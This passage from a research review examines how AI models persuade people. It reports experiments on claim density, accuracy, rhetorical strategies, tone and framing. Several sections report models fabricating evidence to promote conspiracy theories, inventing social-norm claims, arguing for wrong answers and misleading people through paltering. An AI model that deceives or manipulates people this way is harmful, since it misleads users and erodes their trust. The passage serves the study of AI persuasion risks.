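The choice of a logarithm makes little difference here. If every claim had the same effect, losing 4.2 pp from 25 fewer claims would mean 0.17 pp per claim, and 8.5 fewer claims would mean a loss of 1.4 pp. If the loss followed the logarithm of words instead of claims, it would be about 1.8 pp. The prediction depends more on how much of the 4.2 pp was due to the delay. If slow replies caused half of it, the predicted loss for Concise falls to about 0.7 pp, which is well within the interval.

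The experiments also shortened the AI's messages by very different amounts. The Concise AI's first message averaged 198 words, enough for several rebuttals with some explanation, while the constrained AI had 55 words per message. An AI could quite plausibly cut a reply from 445 words to 198 by removing repetition and pleasantries, but would have to leave out evidence to get down to 55.

Shortening may also affect arguments about conspiracy theories and arguments about policy differently. People often come to believe a conspiracy theory because of a few specific pieces of supposed evidence, and participants in Costello and colleagues' study told the AI beforehand what theirs were. Answering them doesn't require dozens of claims. An attitude to a policy can depend on its cost, fairness, practicality and who benefits, so an argument with more claims is more likely to address a consideration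 that matters to the reader. Costello and colleagues also measured confidence that a statement is true, whereas the other study measured agreement with a policy.

Finally, the models were about two years apart. Costello and colleagues used a 2024 model that made 26 claims in a baseline conversation, without instructions to maximise the number. The newer models had instructions to concentrate on information and made 37. A tight word limit may weaken an AI's arguments more if the AI had been filling its messages with facts, although such an AI may also be better at choosing which facts to keep.

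No study has tested these explanations separately. Given the variation in Costello and colleagues' data, a comparison of baseline and Concise conversations would need roughly 10,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss as small as 1.5 points, and their study had 470.

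## Experiments that vary the facts and the rhetorical strategy

An earlier study (*Science*, December 2025) is a better test of what claims contribute to persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's strategy. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. This raises the question of whether claims have to be true to persuade.

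The researchers ran four rounds of conversations across three studies, with two rounds in the first study. People rated a policy before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. Each rating averaged their answers to three questions: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored) and whether it would have good consequences. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a subject such as cats or office work.

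### Eight strategies

The researchers told every model to argue for an assigned position without revealing that it was trying to persuade, and added one of eight instructions. The table compares each with the basic instruction, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Five of the intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third study.

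| Strategy | What the model had to do | Difference from basic in pp (95% interval) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with evidence, figures and studies the user is unlikely to know | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Pick freely from the other strategies | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 12.8 |
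| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the user's moral values and connect the policy to them | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before arguing | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | 2.4 |

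Compared with the control group, the information strategy moved attitudes by 10.60 pp and the basic instruction by 8.34 pp, which makes the information strategy 27 percent more persuasive. Deep canvassing, the least successful strategy, moved attitudes by 1.53 pp less than the basic instruction, but its effect was still nearly 7 pp, most of what the basic instruction achieved. The information strategy was the most persuasive in three of the four rounds. In the other round, debate was ahead by about half a point, which could easily be chance.

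The low scores for listening and moral appeals don't show that these methods fail in general. Deep canvassing and moral reframing both begin with questions, and conversations averaged only seven turns, so the AI had less time to argue. An AI also has no personal experiences to draw on. Under the storytelling instruction, it had to present its story as coming from somebody it had recently spoken to online. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may find an AI less empathic than a human, which would particularly disadvantage these strategies.

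The models followed their instructions, according to grades from GPT-4o. It graded 1,000 of the conversations for all the strategies, and each group scored highest on the strategy it was supposed to use. No human checked those grades.

### Larger models and persuasion training

The models also differed in how much computing power was used to train them. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in that computing power went with a gain of 1.59 pp (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The pattern was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, whose developers train them differently, the estimated gain was only 0.32 pp (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

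How a developer trains a model for conversation can matter more than the model's size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers would expect a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They first had open models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, but this added only 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also used a reward model, a second AI that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The main model wrote at least 12 possible replies each time, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points for open models and about 0.6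 points for commercial ones. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### How claims relate to persuasion

To find out why some versions were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out every fact-checkable claim in the AI's messages. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of these messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. This test was slightly easier than it sounds because the researchers chose messages with evenly spread counts from 0 to 10, which tends to raise a correlation, and took them all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

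People also rated how much they had learned, which provides a second measure that doesn't depend on GPT-4o's counting. Strategies with higher ratings were more persuasive, although being persuaded may itself have raised the ratings.

Three statistics summarise the relation between claims and persuasion. For the slope, the researchers averaged the number of claims and the final attitude for each strategy in each round, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of averages. They then fitted lines that could start at a different height in each round but had to be equally steep:

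*final attitude* = *starting level for the round* + 0.30 × *number of claims*

On this estimate, ten more claims are associated with a rise of 3 points. Their Bayesian regression allows for random error in the averages, but an ordinary least-squares fit to the same 32 pairs also gives 0.30. Fitting each round separately gives slopes of about 0.40, 0.42 and 0.38 in the first three rounds and 0.26 in the last, where the models made far more claims. An extra claim may therefore add less when a conversation already contains many, which would be consistent with the logarithmic scale that the same team used in 2026.

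The correlation measures how closely the eight strategies follow such a pattern, regardless of how steep it is. The published estimate is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99) in their July 2025 preprint.

The third statistic, 44 percent, covers every combination of model, training, strategy and personal tailoring. A machine-learning method called a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the number of claims for each combination. The researchers then measured how much these predictions improved a regression that already included people's first ratings and the study they took part in. They compared this with the improvement from a second random forest, which predicted attitude change directly:

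*share explained* = (gain from predicted claims) ÷ (gain from predicted attitude change)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the basic regression explains 70 percent of the variation in final attitudes, adding the predicted claims raises this to 70.44 percent, and adding the predicted attitude change raises it to 71 percent. The share is then 0.44 ÷ 1, or 44 percent. This share refers to differences between versions of the AI, so it doesn't mean that claims explain nearly half of why people's attitudes differ. For commercial models, the share was 75 percent.

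### Whether the extra claims cause the extra persuasion

The information instruction made the AI more persuasive and increased the number of claims it made, but the extra claims may not have caused the increase in persuasion, because the model was also told to cite experts, correct misconceptions, use analogies and build a logical case. Similarly, deep canvassing reduced the number of claims but also filled part of the conversation with questions.

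If every claim really added 0.30 pp, the difference between any two versions of the AI should be predictable from their claim counts. The table tests this on five comparisons, all from the third study except the one for the reward model.

| Comparison | Extra claims | Predicted gain (pp) | Observed gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024, both using information | 17.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
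| Information against basic | 17.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Norms against basic | 7.6 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Open models with a reward model against those without | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Grok-3 against GPT-4.5, both using information | 13.0 | 3.9 | −3.7 |

The prediction is almost exact for the two versions of GPT-4o but poor for the rest. The norms strategy produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive (interval −1.82 to 0.00). Its instructions were to include local support figures and endorsements, so many of its claims were probably about what other people think. The debate strategy produced about as many claims as the norms strategy but was 2.1 pp more persuasive. The content of the claims therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

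The reward model is a useful test because it selected among replies that followed the same instruction. Its selections added only about one claim per conversation, which would account for about a seventh of its effect. Most of the effect must have come from some other quality of the replies, such as a better choice of argument.

The correlation is also based on less evidence than the number of participants suggests. With only eight strategies to compare, even an ordinary correlation of 0.77 would have an interval from about 0.14 to 0.96. The slope's much narrower interval, 0.23 to 0.38, probably understates the uncertainty because the regression has no term for strategy. It treats the 32 averages as independent, although the same eight strategies recur in every round with the same peculiarities.

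Telling an AI to use information still makes it more persuasive, which fits the large drop in persuasion in the No Facts version of the conspiracy experiment, where GPT-4 had to argue without evidence. But the 0.30 pp per claim is a pattern across these strategies, so a campaigner can't use it to predict how much a sixteenth claim would add to a message with fifteen. Measuring that would take an experiment that keeps the strategy and length fixed and randomises only the number of claims.

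### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the claims by having a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the two fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

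The information strategy lowered accuracy in every commercial model tested. Each cell in this table from the third study gives the average for the other seven strategies, followed by the figure for information.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
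| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

One plausible reason is that the instruction asked for facts the user was unlikely to know. A model that has to supply dozens of such facts may run out of those it has learned reliably and start inventing figures.

Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in open models, and the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

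The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective options. They used a random forest to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. Their actual effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30 percent of which were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conversations.

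The accuracy scores are better for comparing strategies within a study than for judging a particular model. In the second study, 70 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 81 percent in the third, although both studies used the same set of issues. Newer models may also avoid much of the loss in accuracy. A 2026 chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the *Science* study, and 95.7 percent of its claims scored above the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, but it shows that an AI can make many claims per message and still keep most of them accurate.

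### Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

The most persuasive versions made more false claims but also more true ones. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from roughly 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation to roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. The extra persuasion could have come from either the true claims or the false ones.

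Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Some participants talked to a version with the information instruction, and others to a version that was also allowed and told to use fabricated information. The second version was no more persuasive. Its estimated effect was 0.73 percentage points smaller, with an interval from 1.74 smaller to 0.28 larger. But its share of accurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points lower, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that invents most of its evidence.

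The researchers also analysed all the versions together to see whether inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. More inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the studies. In the third study, each accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 pp, and the gain was 0.30 pp smaller (interval 0.08 to 0.51) if the claim was inaccurate. Taken literally, these estimates imply that inaccurate claims had almost no effect.

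By contrast, a later analysis in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. This fits the study's finding that people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

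The two analyses can disagree because neither randomised the accuracy of individual claims. In the *Science* study, Grok-3 made by far the most inaccurate claims and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. If Grok-3 was also worse at choosing or explaining arguments, the regression would attribute some of that weakness to its errors. The small models in the first study create the same problem because they were both inaccurate and unpersuasive. The humans and AIs compared in the 2026 analysis also differ in many ways. Its result is more intuitive, though, because a reader who can't recognise a false claim has no obvious reason to respond to it differently from a true one.

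### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A stronger test is to have an AI argue for conclusions that are mostly false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found 91 percent to be false and 2 percent true.

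The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. Both allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third repeated the second but removed this permission and told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table shows changes in belief and, in brackets, the share of the AI's supporting claims that were false.

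| Version of GPT-4o | People | Arguing for: rise in belief | Arguing against: fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 (26.5% false) | 12.1 (11.8% false) |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 (22.8% false) | 12.9 (4.5% false) |
| Standard, with the accuracy instruction | 818 | 4.6 (5.9% false) | 11.0 (4.0% false) |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at refuting one. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations. People rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory, and thought it gave them more new information.

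Large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory, a difference that does not show up in the averages. Sixteen percent of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to give one up almost completely.

These figures are before-and-after changes, because the experiments had no control group. Random assignment still makes the difference between the two sides reliable, and it was about 26 points in the first experiment. But if everyone's ratings had drifted down by a point or two for other reasons, the AI would look slightly worse at promoting theories and slightly better at refuting them than it really was. It is therefore less certain that the AI was about equally good at both than that it was persuasive in both directions.

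A correction given straight afterwards reversed the increase in belief. One participant was 49 percent confident that the government uses chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Across the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start.

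### Telling the model to be accurate

With the accuracy instruction, arguments for a conspiracy theory lost almost two-thirds of their effect, while arguments against one lost little or nothing. Conversations in both the second and third experiments contained about 1,250 words and about 12 specific, checkable claims. Changing which claims the AI could make therefore had a large effect on persuasion, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the quantity of claims.

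In about 15 percent of the conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, about 64 percent of its effect without the instruction. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments explain about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the conversations where the model didn't really argue for the theory explain the other 3.

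The comparison between the second and third experiments has some weaknesses. Costello and colleagues recruited the participants separately, and those in the third were on average 48 years old, compared with 59 in the second. The researchers also didn't preregister the third experiment, and they changed two instructions at once, removing the model's permission to invent evidence and telling it to be accurate. But within the third experiment, they randomly assigned the AI to refute or promote a theory, and refuting was clearly more effective, whereas the second experiment found no such gap.

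An AI could still mislead people with accurate claims. Even with the instruction, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points on average. Costello and colleagues also analysed the quarter of conversations in each experiment with the most accurate claims. When the AI argued for a theory in these conversations, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 in the third. A model can mislead this way by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. For example, it could make only true statements about secret government programmes and let the reader infer that another one exists.

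The fourth experiment used four commercial models from 2025 and 2026, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had.

| Model | Arguing for: rise in belief | Arguing against: fall in belief | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

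Of these three models, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, so making more false claims brought no visible advantage. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than accuracy.

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and argued against it in 62.5 percent. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people whose AI had been told to raise it. Developers can therefore build in something like the accuracy instruction, but the results for the other three companies' models show that this doesn't happen by default.

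People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after arguments against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points with any model after arguments for it, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Beliefs changed by similar amounts in both directions, so this difference must have some other cause. People may worry more about their reputation when they share a claim that could turn out to be false.

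The accuracy instruction probably matters most when the AI is arguing for a false conclusion. An AI promoting a false conspiracy theory loses its best arguments if it has to be accurate, while one refuting the theory loses little, because good evidence against it is easy to find. In a policy debate, such as whether to ban cars from a city centre, supporters can cite real reductions in crashes and opponents can cite real inconvenience to disabled drivers. An accurate AI might therefore be nearly as persuasive as an inaccurate one on either side of such an issue, but Costello and colleagues tested the instruction only on conspiracy theories.

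## Tone, framing and wording

Two messages can make the same arguments in different styles. One may be friendly and the other impersonal, or one may say "perhaps" where the other says "absolutely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling an AI to use stories or moral appeals made it no more persuasive than a basic instruction did. But telling it to use these styles also changed how many claims it made, so experiments that hold the arguments fixed are a better test of style. The few experiments that come close to doing this suggest that wording can matter, but that warmth and forceful language often don't help.

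### Warmth and references to the reader's background

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth together with contextualization (explaining something in terms of the reader's own life). Their 407 British participants read about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100 before and after questioning an assistant based on GPT-5.4.

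The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and it used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. The warm version added emojis and praise such as "Great question". The contextualized version said it would tailor its explanations to the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. The table shows how many points confidence in the experts fell, adjusted for personality and familiarity with AI.

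| Tone | No reference to background | Reference to background |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.75 | 4.16 |
| Warm | 4.04 | 8.15 |

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth reduced the effect by 7.7 points, and adding only references to the person's background (contextualization) reduced it by 7.6. But when the assistant already used contextualization, adding warmth increased the effect by 4.0 points. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects of warmth, is 11.7 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 21.1. The assistant with both features was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

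Warmth had opposite results with the two kinds of assistant, so an experiment that varied only warmth would have reached a different conclusion depending on which kind it used. Averaging over both kinds obscures this difference, showing that warmth reduced the effect by only 1.9 points (interval from a reduction of 6.5 to an increase of 2.8).

Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one. They also suggest that the references diluted the arguments, since an analogy with somebody's hobby is irrelevant to flood budgets. But dilution can't explain the whole pattern, because contextualization lengthened the answers by 21 words in both tones, from about 98 to 119, and reduced persuasion only in the neutral tone.

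Answer length did not predict persuasion in the statistical model, nor was it significantly correlated with persuasion within any of the four groups. This is weak evidence about length in general, because answers typically differed from their group's average by only 5 to 9 words. The interaction also needs to be replicated, because it would have had to be about a fifth larger for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and significant results from studies with limited power tend to be overestimates.

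The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Across the versions, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

### Framing in two sentences

Strictly, framing means presenting the same information differently, such as labelling beef "75% lean" instead of "25% fat". In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) used a looser kind of framing to encourage greener shopping. Each of their 529 participants chose from either four instant coffees or four hotels that matched their stated preferences. Two of the four options had an environmental feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate.

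Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation of each recommendation. Participants saw one of four versions, whose average lengths were as follows:

- **Preferences only (34 words):** the explanation covered how the product matched what the person wanted.
- **Plain mention (29 words):** it also named the environmental feature of the two greener products.
- **Benefit (37 words):** it described the good that the feature does, such as reducing landfill waste.
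- **Social norm (37 words):** it reported that other customers had chosen the product for that feature.

The plain mention barely changed people's choices compared with explanations that covered only preferences. The share of people who chose a greener product rose to 69 percent with the benefit version and 67 percent with the social norm version. Each group had about 130 people, so the 2-point gap between these versions means little. The plain mention did improve people's ratings of the explanations, another case where a better impression didn't change behaviour.

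Length doesn't seem to explain the result. The preferences-only version was 5 words longer than the plain mention and led to similar choices. Halimeh and colleagues also checked length separately and found that it did not predict what people chose.

But the successful versions also changed the content. "Recyclable packaging" names a feature, while saying that it reduces landfill waste gives a reason to care about it. The social norm version adds a claim about other customers. The published prompt gave the model the person's preferences and the product's attributes but no data on what other people had bought, so the model appears to have made these claims up. The audit of the explanations checked only whether their environmental claims matched the product. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen words can change a choice, but those words added a reason or a claim as well as changing the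 style.

### Why adjusting for length can mislead

The benefit version was 8 words longer than the plain mention because describing a benefit takes more words than naming a feature. Adjusting the results statistically to compare explanations of equal length can create a difference that doesn't exist. Random assignment makes the groups alike only before they see the messages, and the length of those messages is partly a result of the style each group was assigned.

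In this invented example, a chatbot argues in a plain style with one group and a vivid style with another, and half the people in each group are sceptical. The chatbot writes 50 more words to sceptics because they raise more objections, and the vivid style adds another 50 words. The style has no effect on anybody's attitude.

| Style and reader | Words | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, open-minded | 100 | +10 |
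| Plain, sceptical | 150 | +2 |
| Vivid, open-minded | 150 | +10 |
| Vivid, sceptical | 200 | +2 |

The average change is 6 points in both the plain and vivid groups, which correctly shows that style made no difference. Among people who received 150 words, however, those in the plain group are all sceptics, who moved by 2 points, and those in the vivid group are all open-minded, who moved by 10. Adjusting for length therefore makes the vivid style look 8 points more persuasive. A regression that includes both style and length gives the same wrong answer.

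Adjusting for length can also hide a real effect. If a style works partly because it gives the writer room to mention a benefit, holding length constant removes that part of the effect. Halimeh and colleagues left length out of their main analysis for this reason.

Even without these biases, the adjusted result may be too imprecise to use. In the flood experiment, contextualization accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in answer length, so a statistical model could hardly separate their effects. When Yazan and colleagues added length to their model, the estimated effect of contextualization alone shrank by a third and was no longer statistically significant. Judging by the published p-value, its standard error also grew by about a third. They acknowledge that such models can't separate the effects of length and style, and recommend that future experiments match the length of the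 answers in advance, as Landes and colleagues did for moral advice. Researchers could also randomize both features, using short and long versions of each style.

### Neutral, persuasive and propagandistic explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), the explanations had similar lengths from the start. "Narrative" means written in ordinary prose, not told as a story. The 320 participants each made 20 predictions about whether a student would pass a class or someone earned more than a certain income. For each prediction, they saw facts about the person and GPT-4o's own prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time.

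One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write normally, in a persuasive style, or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The propaganda-style explanation described a 28-year-old manager as "a beacon of success and prosperity", while the normal one listed her occupation, education and investment income.

Neutral explanations most clearly increased how often people followed the AI, compared with showing the AI's predictions alone (p = .03). The increase was weaker for the persuasive style (p < .09) and seemed to be partly lost with the propaganda style. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more often as its explanations became more persuasive. These results count against the idea that a more forceful style reliably wins more agreement, but they don't establish that neutral explanations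 work better than persuasive ones, because the comparisons are all with the group that saw no explanation.

Accuracy did not change detectably in any group. In an exploratory analysis, people who were given explanations followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, much as they had in the experiments on factual questions. People took longest to decide after reading propaganda, even though timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

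Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, and had no personal stake in whether a stranger passed a class. Readers might tolerate exaggeration more in a political message they agree with than in one they disagree with.

### Claude against paid human persuaders

Researchers can also examine which stylistic features of the texts are associated with successful persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with 354 human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with either Claude or a person. For each question, the persuader had instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, and quiz takers earned one for correct answers.

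In 67.5 percent of cases, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. Many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, which left less room for Claude to outperform humans when arguing for it.

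Claude's messages were also longer and harder to read. The figures are averages for the persuader's side of the chat about one question.

| Feature | Claude | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 69.9 | 14.2 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| US school grade needed to read the text | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Share of difficult words | 26% | 18% |

Liu and colleagues also counted three kinds of words that express certainty or doubt. Maximizers, such as "completely", mark the extreme end of a scale. Boosters, such as "deeply", mark a high degree, and hedges, such as "maybe", express caution. Relative to message length, Claude used more maximizers than humans did but fewer boosters and hedges.

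### Does conviction explain Claude's lead?

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to see which features might account for Claude's lead, which was about 8 points in these statistical models. For each feature, they multiplied how much more Claude used it by how strongly it was associated with success. The result estimates how many points of the lead the feature could explain.

| Feature | Points of the lead, feature analysed alone (95% interval) | Points of the lead, all features together (95% interval) |
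|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6.5 (0.0 to 12.2) | 4.8 (−1.4 to 10.9) |
| Maximizers | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.7) |

Boosters and hedges explained almost none of Claude's lead over the humans. Only maximizers remained statistically significant when the statistical model included every feature, so Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's extremely confident claims may have helped it win. But even if the estimate is right, maximizers account for less than a fifth of the lead. The estimate for word count is more than three times as large, but it is much less certain because Claude wrote so much more than the humans that the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of Claude being the writer. Length, or the information that came with it, could still explain most of the lead.

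The link with maximizers isn't causal evidence either, since nobody randomised the persuaders' vocabulary. Counting words also ignores their context, so "You are completely wrong" and "I'm not completely sure" both count as using a maximizer. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3, another model from 2024, used maximizers even more often than Claude did but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the first study's human persuaders.

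In their 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI used fewer intensifying words and still won. The quiz study is partly consistent with this, because Claude also used fewer boosters, which are one kind of intensifying word, than humans did. Neither result suggests that people need strong language in general to be persuaded. Maximizers may have helped a little in the quiz, where a confident tone could suggest that the writer knew the right answer. In a policy debate, readers may be less willing to treat certainty as a sign of knowledge, and Wu and colleagues found a neutral tone more effective than an emphatic one.

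### An advantage that shrank

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by about 1 point with each later question, a trend that would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

Claude's success in persuading people fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, and by a statistically non-significant 0.5 points when it argued for the right one. People may have grown tired of its style. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repeated rhetorical patterns and sentence structures, and it found an average of 5.3 in a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 in one with a human. But if style were the only reason for the decline, people should have become less receptive whichever answer Claude argued for.

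It seems more likely that people learned not to trust Claude. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, so they probably noticed that it was misleading them. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. People who caught a human persuader in the same way showed almost no drop (59.1 against 60.0 percent), which makes stubbornness a less plausible explanation.

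These analyses are exploratory, and the quiz was unusual because about half of the advice was deliberately wrong. An assistant that was usually right might keep its advantage longer.

### Longer replies that seem better to their writers

AI can also change the style of what people write to each other. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, studied counterspeech, the replies that ordinary users post to challenge objectionable content. They asked 550 people to reply to two vaccine-sceptical posts. Some wrote alone, and others could use a Gemini model to help with drafting or to rewrite a finished draft.

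People with AI help rated their own replies as more effective (5.98 to 6.16 out of 7) than people who wrote alone did (5.69), but felt that the replies sounded less like them. Rewriting made drafts longer and more complex and added fact-checkable claims. It rarely changed the kind of argument, since most people had relied on logic or statistics from the start.

One version of the tool had buttons that gave people a hint or made a draft "substantial", and people used them in 86 percent of writing sessions. Replies written with at least one button averaged 78 words and 3.3 claims, compared with 64 words and 2.5 claims for replies written with neither. That is about 4.2 and 3.9 claims per 100 words, so the replies written with a button contained more information mainly because they were longer.

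In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the only people who rated the replies were those who wrote them, so it can't show that people are right to think elaborate replies are more effective, as the paper concludes. The study also excluded anyone who thought the risks of vaccines outweigh the benefits, so the writers were not the audience they were trying to persuade. Writers can be poor judges of length. In the study by Weaver and colleagues, Michigan students preferred the list of ten reasons, although it was less convincing.

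The groups with AI help were no more willing to post their replies than the group that wrote alone. Li and colleagues still argue that AI help could encourage more people to speak up, because people who rated their reply as more effective were more willing to post it.

### Models that persuade other models

Recruiting readers is expensive, so some researchers test whether a message from one language model, which can be as short as a paragraph, changes another model's answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), models argued against each other's answers to exam and opinion questions. Some were reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. The researchers sent the other model either the argument alone or the argument with this working, and then replaced the working with other text.

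| Text sent with the argument | Share of answers changed to the persuader's |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

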